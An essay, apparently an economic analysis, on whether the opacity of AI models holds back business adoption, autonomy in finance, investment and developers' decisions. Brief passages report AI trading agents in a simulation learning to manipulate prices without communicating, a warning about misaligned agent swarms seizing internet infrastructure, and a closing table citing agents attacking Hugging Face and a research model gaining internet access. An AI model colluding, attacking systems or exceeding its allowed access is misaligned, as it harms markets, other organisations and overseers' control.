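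Opacity doesn't appear in the US results either. The Census Bureau first asked detailed questions about AI in the winter of 2023–24, and Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use expectations* reports the answers from New Hampshire. Of firms with no plans to use AI, 85.8% said AI was not applicable, 5.7% said the technology was not mature enough, 5% cited privacy or security, and 2.2% cited bias. The survey still used the old wording about goods and services, which may explain why so many firms thought AI didn't apply to them. A firm worried about opacity might have chosen immaturity or bias, since both are harder to judge in a model that nobody can explain.

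Some of the EU firms that cited legal uncertainty may also have been thinking of opacity. A lender might not know whether a court would accept its after-the-fact explanation of a neural network, and a manufacturer might worry about defending a product whose faults it can't explain. But a firm that can't tell whether the AI Act applies to it, or who owns the text a model produces, has a legal problem that interpretability would not solve. Firms that cited legal uncertainty made up 5.9% of EU firms, and the share that had opacity in mind is probably much lower.

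Privacy worries have less to do with opacity. Many firms are presumably afraid of sending customers' data to an outside company, and would be just as afraid if that company understood its model perfectly. Opacity is a smaller part of the problem, because developers can't easily tell which personal details a model has memorised and might repeat.

"Lack of expertise" is mostly a different problem from opacity, although it sounds the most similar. A firm that doesn't know how to choose or install an AI product can hire someone who does, but no one it hires could explain in detail why a large language model produced a particular answer. The ONS found that about 62% of firms citing a lack of expertise were training or retraining staff to use AI, compared with 26% of firms with no barriers. The firms that cited a lack of expertise and were training staff evidently believe they can solve the problem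 themselves.

Firms' answers about law and privacy therefore suggest that opacity has a small effect on whether they use AI at all. But this conclusion has a serious gap, because Eurostat and the ONS both exclude the financial sector, where Amodei thinks opacity matters most. The Bank of England and researchers at Cambridge have surveyed financial firms separately. DSIT included finance but grouped it with real estate. Of the firms in that group that cited unclear regulation, 81% considered it a significant barrier, compared with 72% across all sectors.

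### Adding accuracy and trust to the list

The absence of opacity from the official results is weak evidence that firms don't care about it, because a survey can miss a common concern by leaving it off the list of answers. Accuracy is not among DSIT's options, yet when DSIT's researchers interviewed firms at length, accuracy and data security were the challenges that firms raised most often about using AI safely. YouGov's *Business sentiment tracker* did offer British firms accuracy and reliability as a barrier to AI, and 39% chose it, more than chose any other. Privacy and security came next with 29%.

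The 39% were not necessarily worried about opacity, because a more accurate model would satisfy a buyer who only wants fewer mistakes. Opacity matters to this group mainly if they can't trust the supplier's tests.

Australia's SME AI Pulse survey has findings that relate more directly to opacity. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports that about 65% of small and medium-sized firms that don't intend to adopt AI either distrust its decision-making or strongly prefer to keep human control. 54% said AI was not relevant to them, and 19% didn't know how to use it. Leaver, who works for the government's National AI Centre, calls trust the dominant barrier and argues that firms "need to understand how AI makes decisions".

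The data don't support that conclusion. The 65% combines two different answers, and a small-firm owner may want to keep control of decisions rather than hand them even to a trusted employee. A firm that wants control can also use AI and check its work, as most British users do. Many firms must have given both distrust and irrelevance as reasons, since the two shares add up to well over 100%. Firms that see no use for AI might not adopt it even if they trusted it.

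Since 43% of the Australian firms already used AI to some degree, those that cited trust or control could make up as much as 37% of the total. The closest EU answers, on legal uncertainty and ethics, each account for less than 6% of firms. Australian firms are unlikely to be six times as suspicious of AI as European ones. It is more likely that Eurostat's method misses most of the distrust because it leaves out firms that never considered AI, and that the Australian method picks up a good deal of distrust that doesn't affect what firms do.

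### Surveys that ask about explainability directly

Consultancies and software companies often ask specifically about explainability in their surveys. They usually mean whether someone can give reasons for an output, which may not require interpretability. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said their organisations were working to reduce that risk.

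The difference between those figures matters more than the 40%. People can recognise a risk and still go ahead with a project, because they think the risk is too small to act on or that they can do nothing about it. Similarly, most firms in DSIT's interviews that had concerns about trusting AI said these had not prevented or delayed its use. The interviews covered only 100 firms, all of which had agreed to a second conversation about AI, so they may have been more interested in it than most.

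A survey by Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, found that 52% of data leaders had delayed or blocked AI agents because of concerns about explainability. This is probably the strongest survey result in Amodei's favour, and it is better evidence than a list of risks because it concerns something the firms did. It is consistent with the low figures for firms that avoid AI altogether, because agents act with more autonomy than a chatbot that drafts emails.

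The share of projects affected could be much lower than the 52% of leaders who reported a problem. Suppose each leader is responsible for 20 agent projects, and concerns about explainability delay or block each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 3.6%, about 52% of leaders will have seen it happen at least once. If each leader has just one project, the same survey result means that about half of all projects were delayed or blocked. The economic effect also depends on whether a typical delay lasted a week or a year, and on whether the firm used the time to fix a real fault.

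A question that mentions explainability also makes people more likely to blame it. A project may stall because the agent makes mistakes, the budget runs out and the legal department has doubts. A manager asked about explainability can honestly say it played a part, but might never have mentioned it in answer to an open question. "Explainability" can also refer to something basic, such as a record of which documents an agent opened and which commands it ran. Ordinary software can keep that record, so a firm that delayed an agent for lack of one was not waiting for advances in interpretability.

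Dataiku and McKinsey both benefit if executives worry about explainability, because one sells tools for managing AI and the other sells advice. Sponsors have more influence over which questions they ask and which answers become headlines than over the answers themselves, and there is no reason to think either firm made up its results. For example, reporting that 48% of data leaders had never delayed an agent over explainability would be much less useful as advertising than reporting the share who had, although both figures come from the same data.

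In a survey on AI in compliance work, 72% of vendors cited explainability as a problem, but only 43% of institutions did. Vendors may exaggerate the problem because they have a solution to sell. They may also hear about it often, since a customer who doesn't want a product can politely blame its lack of explanations rather than its price. The institutions' figure is the better guide to demand because they decide whether to buy, though some of their staff may know less than vendors about what an examiner will ask. 43% is still a large share, but the survey figure doesn't show how many institutions turned a product down.

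To find out which firms have given up AI projects because the models were opaque, a researcher could ask each firm to list every AI project it proposed in the past year and say whether it launched, restricted, postponed or dropped each one. Managers would give their reasons in their own words before seeing a list of possible reasons. For each project the firm held back, the researcher would then ask whether a sound explanation of the model would have changed the decision if its accuracy had stayed the same. The answers would be guesses about a hypothetical, but they would help distinguish firms that dislike opacity from those that have given up a project because of it.

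## How much authority financial firms give AI

In the latest British survey of financial firms, 86% used AI, but only 2% of those that answered detailed questions had given an AI agent broad freedom to act. Many financial firms also admit that they don't fully understand the models they use. Opacity has therefore done little to keep AI out of finance, contrary to Amodei's fear, but it could still explain why firms let AI decide so little. But firms also have other reasons for caution, including ordinary errors, rules about who is responsible and the habits of their risk departments.

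### Use without full understanding

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, survey firms about AI every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of the 118 firms that responded used AI. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the technology and 34% claimed a complete one. Even if every firm that claimed a complete understanding was already using AI, about 60% of users did not claim one.

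Nobody can interpret large neural networks in the strict sense, so the 34% are very unlikely to have meant that. But foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses that firms reported. The most common type, at 32%, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Firms can usually estimate which factors affected such a model's output, and 64% of the firms using AI calculated Shapley values to do so.

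Unlike the national surveys, this one listed explainability as a possible constraint. It came third among the constraints that did not involve regulation:

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Lack of talent or skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

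Far more firms cite opacity as a problem when a survey asks about it, although only 16% considered it a large constraint. Three-quarters of the firms used AI anyway, so for most of them opacity must have affected which uses they chose, how quickly they introduced them or how much authority they gave the models.

Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous in 2024. The opacity of large language models is unlikely to be the main reason, because firms rarely gave full autonomy even to models that they could explain fairly well. Foundation models were only 17% of uses, so even if none of them was fully autonomous, at most about 2.4% of the other uses were.

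### Agents on a short lead

By 2026, many firms were also using AI agents. The results of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) are based on 196 firms, but only 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

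| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some independence, but get approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. If the 105 were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 7%. They may also not be typical, because firms with something to report about agents are probably more willing to complete a long survey about AI.

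The 2% also makes firms look more cautious than they are. Nearly half let agents act within predefined rules, which can amount to a good deal of autonomy if the rules are loose. Like the bank in the earlier example, which capped the size of payments, these firms limit the damage an agent can do instead of trying to understand it. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes a global survey that describes specialised financial products with enough regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in "to be trusted with higher autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks".

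Firms are most cautious where an agent could move money or settle a customer's case. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. By comparison, 16% already used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did or planned to. The most common agents helped employees with office work or wrote code.

The autonomy figures for 2024 and 2026 look the same but measure different things, since the first 2% is a share of AI uses and the second a share of firms. They can't show whether firms have become more willing to let AI act alone. The two regulators also warn against comparing the surveys too closely, because different firms responded and the scope changed. With that caution, these figures are roughly comparable:

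| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Most important AI systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |

### Taking the vendor's word

The last row of the table is evidence that firms don't always avoid models they don't understand. Third parties now supply more than half of the systems that firms rate as most important, and firms understand these systems much less well than their own. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 24% of firms report deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they developed themselves. For third-party AI, 81% rely on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

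Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary commercial secrecy, which vendors could reduce by disclosing how they built and tested their products. But if a product runs on a large language model, the vendor may not have built that model, and even with that disclosure the bank would be relying mainly on test results.

Limited transparency was a major constraint on using third-party AI for 34% of firms, second only to information security and resilience, at 40%. In addition, 54% cited applying model risk management principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty. Validation is hard when a bank can't see the training data and the vendor may update the model at any time. Third-party AI has spread anyway, probably because few banks could build a comparable language model themselves.

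Relying on the same few vendors also means that one fault could affect many firms at once, a risk that worries insurers too. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The UK Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. That oversight covers whether their services keep running but doesn't require them to explain how a model reaches its answers. Banks remain responsible for checking what they buy.

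### What firms and regulators worry about

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI to some extent. Agents were in use at 52% of firms, but more than half of those were still running pilots.

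The researchers asked firms separately about obstacles to adoption and about risks. Talent (41%) and data (40%) were the most common obstacles, followed by money and resources (29%) and technology and infrastructure (28%). Vendors said data was the main obstacle for their financial clients (66%), and they often mentioned old computer systems that don't share information. Opacity was not among the six most common obstacles for firms, vendors or regulators.

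It ranked higher as a risk, above all for regulators:

| Risk | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and unreliable outputs | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Loss of human oversight | 55% | 51% | 42% |
| Opacity and lack of explainability | 37% | 43% | 56% |

Regulators and firms differed by 19 points over opacity, the largest gap for any risk the researchers compared. The researchers suggest that regulators need explanations to judge whether a decision was fair and who should answer for it, while firms may care less about tracing a model's logic if they trust its results. That seems right, and it means opacity could limit AI even in firms that don't mind it, if their regulators do. Seventy-nine percent of the regulators called explainability and interpretability important or critical to their objectives, although most of these said it was only one factor among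 several.

Only half of the financial firms in the Cambridge sample used any method to explain their models, and the rest either didn't or weren't sure. Just over half of the vendors (52%) said their financial clients had little or no expertise in such methods. In the 2024 British survey, 81% of firms using AI had some method, but the Cambridge sample is much wider and includes many firms in poorer countries. Some firms may also have decided that methods designed for tables of credit data would reveal little about a chatbot.

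### Project Noor

If a bank chooses the method for explaining its AI model, its supervisor has to trust that choice. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is developing Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA to give supervisors their own tools. The planned prototype would combine explanation methods with risk analysis, so that supervisors can check how transparent a bank's model is, whether it treats groups of customers fairly and how well it performs when inputs change. Banks remain responsible for explaining their own models, and Noor does not set a standard they must meet.

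The project's workshops brought together central banks, supervisors, insurers' regulators and financial institutions. Participants reported little appetite for using generative or agentic AI where the stakes are high, partly, they said, because some supervisors had not yet issued detailed guidance for these models. Until a supervisor decides how much explanation it requires, a bank can't easily tell whether its own is enough. Some institutions already used explanation methods, but each did so in its own way, and they had no common "supervisory language" for discussing the results.

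Noor could help with that uncertainty even if its tools reveal little about how a large network works internally. Its backers want it to make human oversight "meaningful, rather than perfunctory". For a credit-scoring model, for example, a supervisor could find that the bank's stated reasons change when recalculated with another standard method. Today's tools are much weaker for language models, and presenting unreliable explanations in a common format might give supervisors too much confidence. For those models, agreement about which tests to run would probably be more useful.

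### Trading transparency for performance

FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. SAS, which sells software for managing AI, and Microsoft, which sells AI, sponsored the research. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 299 of the 300 banks used some form of AI in credit and risk decisions. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) adds that AI already made such decisions autonomously at scale in only 10% of them. Most executives (76%) expected AI to do so within five years.

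The 10% is consistent with the 2% in the British survey, which concerned agents with broad freedom. A bank that lets a conventional scoring model approve credit cards might well count itself in the 10%.

The executives also had to choose between a model with little or no transparency and one they could explain, and 63% would consider the opaque one if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity. The question did not specify how much better the model had to be, so an executive who would accept an opaque model for a 1% gain would have given the same answer as one who wanted 30%. Agreeing to consider a model in a survey is also easier than defending it to a supervisor, and a firm that uses a model may not let it make decisions alone.

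When asked why they limited autonomous decisions, 79% of respondents cited a lack of trust in the quality of their data and 77% cited regulation or compliance, as a main or contributing reason, so at least 56% cited both. Distrust of data has little to do with opacity, because bad data would produce bad results even in a model that everyone understood. Concern about regulation could include opacity, since a bank may fear being required to explain a decision that it can't, but it also covers privacy, record-keeping and much else.

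Many of the banks would struggle to control a model with more authority. Only 18% had fully working governance for AI, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" to shut off a model that crosses set limits. A Wolters Kluwer study, reported in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), found most banks unprepared to stop or report a failing model. Stopping a model quickly is one of the easier substitutes for understanding it, so a bank that can't do so has good reason to keep a person in charge. The sponsors, particularly SAS, benefit from these findings, but British firms reported a similar lack of controls to their regulators. Almost all of the British firms had an AI policy, while only about half reported continuous monitoring.

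Banks may also be less cautious in practice than their written limits suggest. In the FT Longitude survey, 92% of executives said that at least one AI model at their bank ran outside formal governance, and on average a fifth of models did.

### Limits on AI trading

Trading is the closest real case to Amodei's example of high-stakes finance. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). All four have the money and expertise to test a model thoroughly, so their caution is more informative than that of a small firm that has never tried.

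For decades, financial firms have let conventional programs execute trades in fractions of a second, far too quickly for a person to approve each one. They control these programs by limiting order sizes and total losses. Even so, in 2012 the US firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because it installed new trading software incorrectly. The losses mounted because its engineers, who could read every line of the code, didn't find the fault and stop the program in time.

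A firm might still treat a language model differently. Knight's engineers could eventually work out what had gone wrong and correct it. If an AI model made a similar mistake, a firm could remove the model or tighten its limits, but might not know what else would trigger the same behaviour. That uncertainty would add to a risk trading firms already take.

Regulators also worry about the combined effect of AI models at different firms. Better understanding of a single model would only partly address this, because a firm could understand its own model perfectly and still not foresee what the models would do together. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify swings in prices and shortages of cash, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. Agents at different firms might react to the same information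 in the same way and all sell at once. 凤凰网 also describes a simulation by researchers at Wharton, a US business school, in which AI trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices without communicating, by responding to one another's actions.

### Opacity, errors, accountability or habit

Opacity probably limits how much autonomy financial firms give AI more than it limits adoption, but the surveys don't show that it is the main limit on autonomy. Firms in the Cambridge survey named unreliable outputs as a risk almost twice as often as opacity. A more accurate model would reassure them even if it were no easier to understand. The two worries overlap, because a firm that knew when a model would invent facts could check only those cases.

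Risk departments, which check the work of the teams introducing AI, remain cautious and may delay deployment, according to the Bank of England's (2026) summary of three roundtables it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Part of the reason is a shortage of people who understand AI. Risk departments also want to be able to show fully that they have met supervisors' expectations, which they have traditionally done by explaining how a model turns inputs into outputs. Several participants said this approach was not tenable for increasingly complex models and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

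Opacity therefore causes delay partly because firms still use approval procedures designed for simpler models. If supervisors and risk departments accepted good test results instead, some of the delay would disappear even if the models stayed just as opaque. Most participants did not blame the rules themselves, and several praised the British guidance on model risk as pragmatic. Participants also mentioned delays unrelated to understanding models, such as data protection assessments and slow contract negotiations with vendors.

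Even if AI models were transparent, financial firms would still keep people involved for accountability. British rules make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a financial firm, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Such a manager may want an employee to approve large payments on record, even if the employee makes more mistakes than the model. There is no agreement on who else should be responsible for harm from AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators thought the financial institution should bear the main responsibility, compared with 18% of firms, which more often preferred to decide case by case. In November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations for firms and technology providers in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which gives British firms some guidance.

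Security is another reason firms limit AI's authority. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that JPMorgan uses its own AI models to detect fraud and write software but restricts outside agents' access to its systems because of security concerns. UBS, meanwhile, has given its employees more than 12,700 personal agents. Firms also fear that their staff will forget how to do the work if AI does all of it, which the Cambridge researchers counted as part of the loss of human oversight.

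Habit is the hardest cause to measure. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables disagreed about whether risk departments were too cautious. A study by the research company IDC, described by IT-Online, placed 47% of banks in a "trust dilemma", but this group combines banks that underuse reliable AI with banks that rely too much on AI they have not validated, so the figure doesn't measure how many are too cautious. AI agents are also new, and a sensible firm would start them on tasks where mistakes do little harm, however well it understood how they work.

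The regulators could learn more by comparing systems within the same firm. Far more firms report deep knowledge of the systems they developed themselves than of third-party ones. If understanding affects how much autonomy firms grant, they would give more to their own systems for tasks with similar stakes. The comparison would be imperfect because firms may build their own systems for the tasks they want to automate. But a firm that gave both kinds the same limited authority would probably be limiting it for reasons other than opacity.

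### What human review costs

None of these surveys measures how much money firms lose by keeping people in charge. The closest figure is in Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), where 50% of banks say governance and compliance barriers limit the performance of their AI. Grant Thornton sells advice on governance, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the possible savings these banks lose because of the barriers.

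Suppose a bank prepares 100,000 loan files a year, and each takes an employee an hour and costs $60. AI could prepare them for almost nothing, saving nearly $6 million. If an employee spends 20 minutes reviewing each file, review costs $2 million, a third of the possible saving.

The bank recovers some of that money by catching errors. If one file in 200 contains an error that would cost the bank $2,000, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, they prevent $800,000 in losses. The bank pays the other $1.2 million to protect itself against rarer and larger losses, to satisfy its supervisors or because it has always reviewed loan files.

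Suppose researchers could show the bank that the model had no hidden fault that could cause a very large loss. If fear of such a fault was the only reason for the extra spending, the bank could stop reviewing files and gain $1.2 million a year, or 20% of the possible saving. If a senior manager still wanted an employee to check every file, the bank would gain nothing.

The bank could also save money without understanding the model any better. In Ahuja's tests of language models, including sources and confidence levels in the output cut the share that people had to check to 49%. A similar reduction at the bank would save about $1 million a year, less the cost of any additional errors that reached customers.

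## Investment in AI and developers' decisions to delay

Banks may limit what AI decides, but investors have been eager to fund its development. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had postponed training its next model. Investors have funded AI despite its opacity, though they might pay more for models that someone could explain. Developers mostly attribute their delays to security, misuse and unintended model behavior, and only some of those problems come from a lack of understanding.

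### How much money is going into AI

At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors that it would spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment during the year. Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Together, the three companies planned to spend about half a trillion dollars, mostly on data centres for training and running AI models, although Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. Companies often revise such plans during the year.

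They are borrowing heavily to pay for this. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Much of the money goes to Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips. In November 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier. About 93% of that came from data centres, according to Xinhua's report on the results.

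AI laboratories have also raised large sums. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in funding from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Anthropic raised $30 billion privately the same month, before its much larger public offering.

Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because they can count the same money more than once. Suppose a cloud company borrows $10 billion and invests it in a laboratory, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then uses that income to buy chips. The same $10 billion has appeared as a bond, a funding round, cloud revenue and chip revenue.

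Arrangements like this help to explain why the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If a data centre doesn't earn enough to repay its debts, it may be hard to tell in advance which lenders and investors will lose money. Interpretability research can't help with that, because the missing information is in contracts and company accounts rather than in the models. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but warns that the financing makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

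### Whether investors price opacity

Investors price opacity if they pay less for an AI company because nobody can explain its models. A standard formula shows how that could happen. It values a company at D/(r − g), where D is the cash the company will pay its owners next year, r is the annual return investors require and g is the growth rate of those payments.

Suppose an AI company will pay out $10 billion next year, the payments grow by 5% a year and investors require a 10% return. The company is then worth $200 billion. If opacity keeps it out of markets that would have provided a tenth of that cash, its value falls to $180 billion. If opacity instead makes investors nervous enough to require 11%, its value falls to about $167 billion.

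The second effect is probably smaller than it looks. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies doesn't need much compensation for the risk that a fault ruins one of them, because the others will usually be fine. The investor should worry more, as insurers do, about a fault in a model that many of those companies use, because it could harm them all at once.

Outsiders see only a company's final valuation. A company worth $180 billion may have lost a tenth of its business because its models are poorly understood, or it may have had less business to begin with. No published estimate seems to separate the two.

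Microsoft warned investors in its 2024 annual report that AI algorithms or training methods might be flawed. Companies list risks like this partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and they rarely attach a probability or an amount. These warnings don't show whether limited understanding of AI affects investment, because an investor could read one and still pay the same price for the shares.

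The Bank of England reports repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings. It attributes volatile asset prices partly to uncertainty about how quickly companies will build data centres and how much AI investment will turn into earnings. The opacity of AI models could add to that uncertainty, since nobody knows when banks will trust agents to release payments, but so could competition, electricity supplies and chip prices. In its summary, the Bank mentions recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control AI agents, but treats them as a growing source of cyber and operational risk, not as a cause of the price swings.

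The reaction to Anthropic's postponed training run is the closest thing to a direct test of how investors view delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose. They should have fallen if investors had seen the delay only as lost sales. Some investors may have thought that extra caution made a disaster less likely.

However, one day's trading is very weak evidence. The shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, so nobody had much idea how far they moved on an ordinary day. The delay may also have seemed too short to matter. At a required return of 10%, a six-week delay in all of a model's profits reduces their present value by only about 1%, provided rivals don't take the customers in the meantime. And even investors who welcomed the delay might have been thinking about stolen models or hackers and had no opinion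 on interpretability.

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about rare disasters. Suppose an AI company owes $50 billion and is certain to be worth $100 billion when the debt falls due. Lenders and shareholders will each get $50 billion. Now suppose nobody knows whether its model has a serious hidden fault, so the company is equally likely to be worth $20 billion or $180 billion. Its average value is still $100 billion, but lenders will get either $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion. Shareholders will get either nothing or $130 billion, an average of $65 billion, so they gain an average of $15 billion at the lenders' expense.

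Limited understanding of AI models might therefore raise the interest rates that AI companies pay before it lowers their share prices. But this effect would be hard to detect among the largest borrowers. Amazon and Alphabet can repay their bonds from retail or advertising income even if an AI project fails, so their lenders can mostly ignore what happens inside a model.

Some of the worst losses would also fall on people who have no investment in the developer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that within 6–12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and the developer's contracts may limit what its customers can recover. So investors who understand this risk perfectly could still leave most of it out when they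 value the developer. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, which would make investors bear more of the cost.

### What record spending leaves out

Opacity can reduce investment in AI even when investment is at a record high. Suppose companies would spend $1 trillion a year on data centres if they understood their models, but opacity closes the markets that would justify a tenth of that spending. They spend $900 billion instead. If they spent $450 billion the year before, investment has doubled, but it is still $100 billion lower than it would have been without opacity.

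The missing tenth is a made-up number, and the real one can't be calculated from the spending figures. Those figures fit Amodei's claim that opacity keeps AI out of finance and safety-critical work, but they fit the view that opacity makes no difference equally well. Investors may be funding chatbots and coding tools, whose users can check the results, while expecting very little from finance and safety-critical markets.

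A data centre can outlast several generations of models, so an investor who finances one today may be counting on researchers to make later models less opaque and easier to trust. If so, a long run of disappointing results in interpretability could reduce future investment.

Opacity could even increase spending on computers. Developers often improve models by making them larger or training them for longer, because nobody knows in detail which parts of a model its performance depends on. If researchers found out, developers might get the same performance from fewer chips. Cheaper AI would then attract more customers, so total spending might fall or rise. Spending on computers would therefore be a bad measure of how much opacity had been holding people back.

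### Why competition may favour capability

Tran argues that opacity persists partly because it suits the companies building AI. Venture capitalists want rapid growth and a dominant market share, which gives developers a reason to put performance before explanation. Tran's example is Tesla, which chose end-to-end neural networks over modular or rule-based systems for its driving software, despite repeated safety controversies.

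The argument is plausible, partly because buyers can judge what a model can do much more easily than how well its developer understands it. A developer can show customers that its new model finishes a task the old one couldn't, but it would struggle to show them that its researchers can now explain 60% of a model's behaviour instead of 50%, or what that improvement is worth.

Tran also describes opacity as a competitive asset, pointing out that models anyone can download have lagged behind private ones by 5–12 months. This argument is about secrecy rather than a lack of understanding, since publishing a model's weights doesn't explain how they work. The lag may also exist because private developers have more money and computing power, so it doesn't show how much they gain from secrecy.

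Developers may also expect transparency rules to slow them down. In a 2022 survey cited by Tran, half of AI start-ups thought the EU's AI Act would slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. But considering these options didn't commit them to anything, and start-ups had a good reason to sound worried while politicians were still writing the law. The Act also contains many duties unrelated to explaining a model.

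A developer's incentives depend heavily on who benefits from its discoveries. Suppose two laboratories each have a team that could improve either capability or interpretability. The table shows invented figures for one laboratory's annual profit, in billions of dollars.

| What the laboratory's team does | Rival works on capability | Rival works on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| **Both can use any interpretability findings** | | |
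| Capability | 10 | 14 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 12 |
| **Each keeps its findings to itself** | | |
| Capability | 10 | 9 |
| Interpretability | 13 | 12 |

If two laboratories share their findings, each does better by working on capability, whatever the other does, because it can use the other's interpretability research for free. Both end up with $10 billion, although each would have had $12 billion if both had worked on interpretability. If they keep their findings private, each does better by working on interpretability, whatever the other does, because it attracts customers who want explanations.

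In April 2025, Amodei promised that Anthropic would try to profit from interpretability, and told competitors that if they didn't want this to happen, "you too should invest more in interpretability!" He was trying to make competition for customers a reason to do the research.

The reply is in tension with another part of Amodei's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that Anthropic hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes safety methods and other companies adopt them. But the more freely Anthropic publishes an interpretability method, the less it can charge for having it. A company could share its basic research and sell products built on it, as is common in other industries, but rivals would still get part of the benefit.

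Amodei also relies on competition for staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice to please their new employer, which gives the other company a false idea of how much the practice matters.

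Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Neither claim shows that buyers will pay extra for a model because its developer understands it.

### The small market for interpretability

Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs Cammarata, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That is a lot for a young research company, but Nvidia takes in as much revenue in about three hours, and Anthropic's public offering raised 540 times as much.

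The comparison understates how much the industry cares. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund interpretability research in-house and don't publish its cost separately. The research also needs much less computing power than training a large model, which is why Amodei has encouraged academics to take it up. It mostly needs talented people, so it can make progress on a small fraction of what data centres cost.

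Even so, the sum seems small if investors think that poor understanding of models costs a lot of money. One percentage point of extra return on half a trillion dollars of spending would be worth $5 billion a year, more than 30 times what Goodfire raised. Investors may doubt that understanding models would add that much. Or they may believe it would, but hold back because they expect the research to fail or everyone else to get the benefit.

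Goodfire's customers want different things. Rakuten bought a way to detect personal data. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, worked with Goodfire to study Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Scientists may want to look inside such a model because it has learned something about biology that they don't know. Amodei noted in 2025 that models predict the structure of DNA and proteins well, but in ways that often give people no biological insight.

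Scientific research may turn out to be the best market for interpretability, because the customers are buying the explanation itself. A drug company that needs to know which gene to target can't do much with an accurate prediction alone. Selling these explanations creates a new use for models that scientists were already willing to run, but it doesn't remove an obstacle to using AI in banking or transport.

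### The reasons developers gave for delays

Developers have held back some of their own work since August 2026, at a time when they had plenty of money to continue.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it delayed or restricted | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Agents' attacks on Hugging Face; signs that the Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
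| September 1 | OpenAI | Release of Astra without stronger safeguards | Confirmation of Astra's hacking ability |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
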